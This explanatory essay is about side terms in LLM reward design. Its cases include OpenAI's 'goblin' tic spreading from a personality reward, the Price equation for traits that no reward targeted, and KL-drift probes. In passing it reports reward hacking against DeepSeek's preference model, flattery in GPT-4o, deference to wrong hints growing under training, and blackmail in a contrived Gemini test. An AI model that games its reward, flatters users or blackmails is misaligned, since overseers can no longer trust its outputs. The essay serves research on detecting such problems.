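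### A reward that favoured goblins

In the second case, users complained in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for them to be included in the search. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

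After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen an optional personality called Nerdy. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

That figure does not by itself show that a reward was responsible, because Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. A model could mention goblins in following those instructions, even if it had not been trained to mention them. But goblin mentions had grown from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training.

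To test this, OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not, and to check how each reward had scored the two groups. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

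Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, tend to produce both goblins and high scores for playfulness. If OpenAI had pooled all the tasks, mentioning goblins could have seemed to raise the reward even if it had no effect. GRPO similarly scores each response against others to the same prompt, so the same-task comparison measures a difference that can influence training.

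Outputs containing "goblin" may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the word or the playfulness raised their scores. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same outputs and scoring them again. The word becomes more common whichever one raised the scores.

The Nerdy reward may well have produced the personality OpenAI wanted without any loss on the main objective, but it also led the model to learn a habit that nobody had asked for. In this case, the side term neither dominated training nor was ignored.

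### How the habit outgrew the reward

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit appeared without the prompt too. The company tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

Shared parameters would explain this. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If training raises the score for "goblin" by the same amount in every context, its probability is multiplied by about the same factor everywhere, provided the word is rare. If that factor were three, a mention rate of 1% under the Nerdy prompt would become about 3%, and a rate of 0.01% elsewhere would become 0.03%. The second increase is tiny, but it applies to nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic.

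Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the growth of untargeted habits with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. For a habit that is visible in the response itself, the change in its average level T after one update is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if a response shows the habit and 0 otherwise, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose 1% of responses mention a goblin, and an update makes those responses 2% more likely on average. The rate rises to 1.02%. A hundred updates of the same relative size would raise it to about 7%.

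This can happen even when the reward does not measure the habit. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from "another person", and the share of correct hints varied between runs. After 100 updates, they measured how often a wrong hint changed the model's answer.

| Correct hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
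|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 at each level |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. When hints are right more often than that, answers that agree with them tend to be correct more often than other answers, so a reward for correctness can also reinforce agreement. Runs with the same reward and the same kind of hints ended very differently, so a single run without problems is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

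This shows that deference can grow without any reward for pleasing the user, so removing the ratings reward might not have removed all of GPT-4o's flattery. The equation is true by definition for habits of this kind, so the close agreement in the experiments (within 0.016 at the end of training) mainly shows that sampled responses are enough to estimate the covariance. As Soubki and colleagues point out, the equation accounts for past changes but does not forecast later ones.

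The word "goblin" also spread through training on generated text. Companies often use a model's own outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the word more common, outputs containing it become fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training makes the model more inclined to use it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

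GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This increase is what the loop would produce, but it does not show how much the loop contributed, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause and the old reward may still have been in use for part of that training.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which produced a visible drop in creature mentions for GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction against mentioning the creatures.

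The filter may be the least reliable of these measures. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that removing examples of an unwanted trait from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits they studied in a Gemini model included confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping some small sets of prompts left these traits in place, but having a different model write the responses to those prompts removed them. The traits seemed to come from the model that wrote the text, even when no example plainly displayed them.

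In a more extreme experiment, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait through ten generations of models after the training data has changed from text about owls to numbers. The share of responses showing the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth, while none of 300 responses from the original model showed it. This kind of transfer through unrelated data is known from models that share the same starting parameters, so it may not apply between two versions of GPT. A single word is also much easier to filter than a tendency to blackmail, although a filter for only goblins and gremlins would have missed mentions of pigeons.

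### Side terms that worked, and what they cost

DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language, by contrast, worked with only a small measured drop in performance. It was calculated by counting words, so there was no learned judge whose errors the model could exploit. Its maximum was 1, which a correct chain of reasoning can reach. DeepSeek added it to the total without scaling it down, but its influence was probably modest. If half the responses in a group are correct and the group's language scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, the effective weight of the language reward is about 0.06.

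For the same model, DeepSeek also trained a neural network to predict which answers people would find helpful. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training on these preference scores led to reward hacking. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. Like the ratings in ChatGPT, these scores measured approval rather than a property that a program can check.

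Keeping to one language can reduce accuracy more in other settings. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that reasons in the language of the question. Removing the language reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would have deleted the reward as harmful.

Some side terms help with the main task. *DeepDive* (2025) trains an agent to search the web. Without a strict format reward, the agent's accuracy stayed near 8% with almost no improvement, while accuracy with the reward was about two points higher throughout training. Two points is only about five of the 266 test questions, so this result is suggestive at best. A penalty for redundant searches cut tool calls by roughly 14% without lowering accuracy.

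### Finding the cause before release

When the training reward rises and test results fall, Verma recommends first checking each part of the reward, then auditing the agent's behaviour. Logging each part separately might have shown the ratings reward for GPT-4o climbing while the primary signal stalled. It would not have exposed the goblin problem, because OpenAI wanted the score for the Nerdy personality to rise.

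For that, the designer has to ask what each term favours. OpenAI's comparison works for any term and any feature of a response that a program can detect:

uplift = (average score with the feature) − (average score without it)

The designer calculates this within each task and then averages over tasks, using stored outputs and their separate scores, without any new training. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking untargeted traits throughout training. Nobody can list every trait in advance, and few people would have thought to check for pigeons, but a program can rank all words by how much more common they have become and then calculate the uplift for those at the top.

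Once a designer knows about an unwanted behavior, the obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. This penalty is another side term, and someone has to choose its weight.

The designer also needs a measure of the main objective that no reward uses. Codeforces provided one for DeepSeek, but OpenAI's A/B test didn't qualify because it used the same ratings as the reward. Even a held-out measure can miss qualities it wasn't meant to cover, so the testers' vague unease about GPT-4o deserved a closer look.

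Logs and held-out tests can show that something has gone wrong, but finding out which term caused it usually takes extra training runs. Removing one term at a time costs one run per term. As the table of three changes shows, this can clear every suspect when several terms push in the same direction, so the designer may also have to remove related terms together. (The indifference test for a penalty that is too small is cheaper, because it needs only arithmetic.)

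The opposite approach is to train on each term alone. Li and colleagues do this with short probe runs, each of which starts from the same model and trains on a single reward for 300 steps. They then measure how far the model has moved, using a KL divergence per token:

drift = KL(π_probe ‖ π_start) / (average response length)

They estimate this from the probe's responses to 256 prompts it has not trained on. In mathematics, the rewards for brevity and for negative answers moved the two Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times further than the correctness reward did. In programming, the speed rewards moved them 12 to 21 times further. Correctness had the smallest drift in every setting, so the probe results identified it as the reward for the gate to protect, without anyone specifying the main reward.

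The direction of the divergence matters because the forward KL samples responses from the starting model, which almost never produces the new behaviour, even if the trained probe produces it in half its responses. Li and colleagues use the reverse KL, which samples from the trained probe.

| Original frequency of the new behaviour | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 6.2 | 0.69 |
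| One in a billion | 9.7 | 0.69 |

The forward KL reflects only the loss of half the old behaviour, while the reverse KL also reflects how unusual the replacement is. In the mathematics experiments, the forward KL ranked brevity and correctness in the wrong order for the 4B model, at 0.15 and 0.68 respectively.

Dividing by length, however, makes the same total drift about 34 times as large per token in a 9-token response as in a 310-token one. Li and colleagues divide by length to compare probes with very different response lengths, but for a brevity reward the division could account for much of the gap. Reporting the total drift as well would show how much of the gap comes from the division.

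Drift is best treated as a reason to read the probe's outputs, because its size alone does not prove that a reward is good or harmful. A reward that the model cannot learn would barely move it, while a reward for answering in another language should change it a great deal. A model trained on user ratings alone might have flattered people so heavily that every tester would have noticed.

Short probes can also miss damage that builds slowly. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, an ordinary length penalty looked worthwhile at step 400 but had ruined accuracy by step 1,200. Reading the outputs of a 300-step probe might not reveal such a problem.
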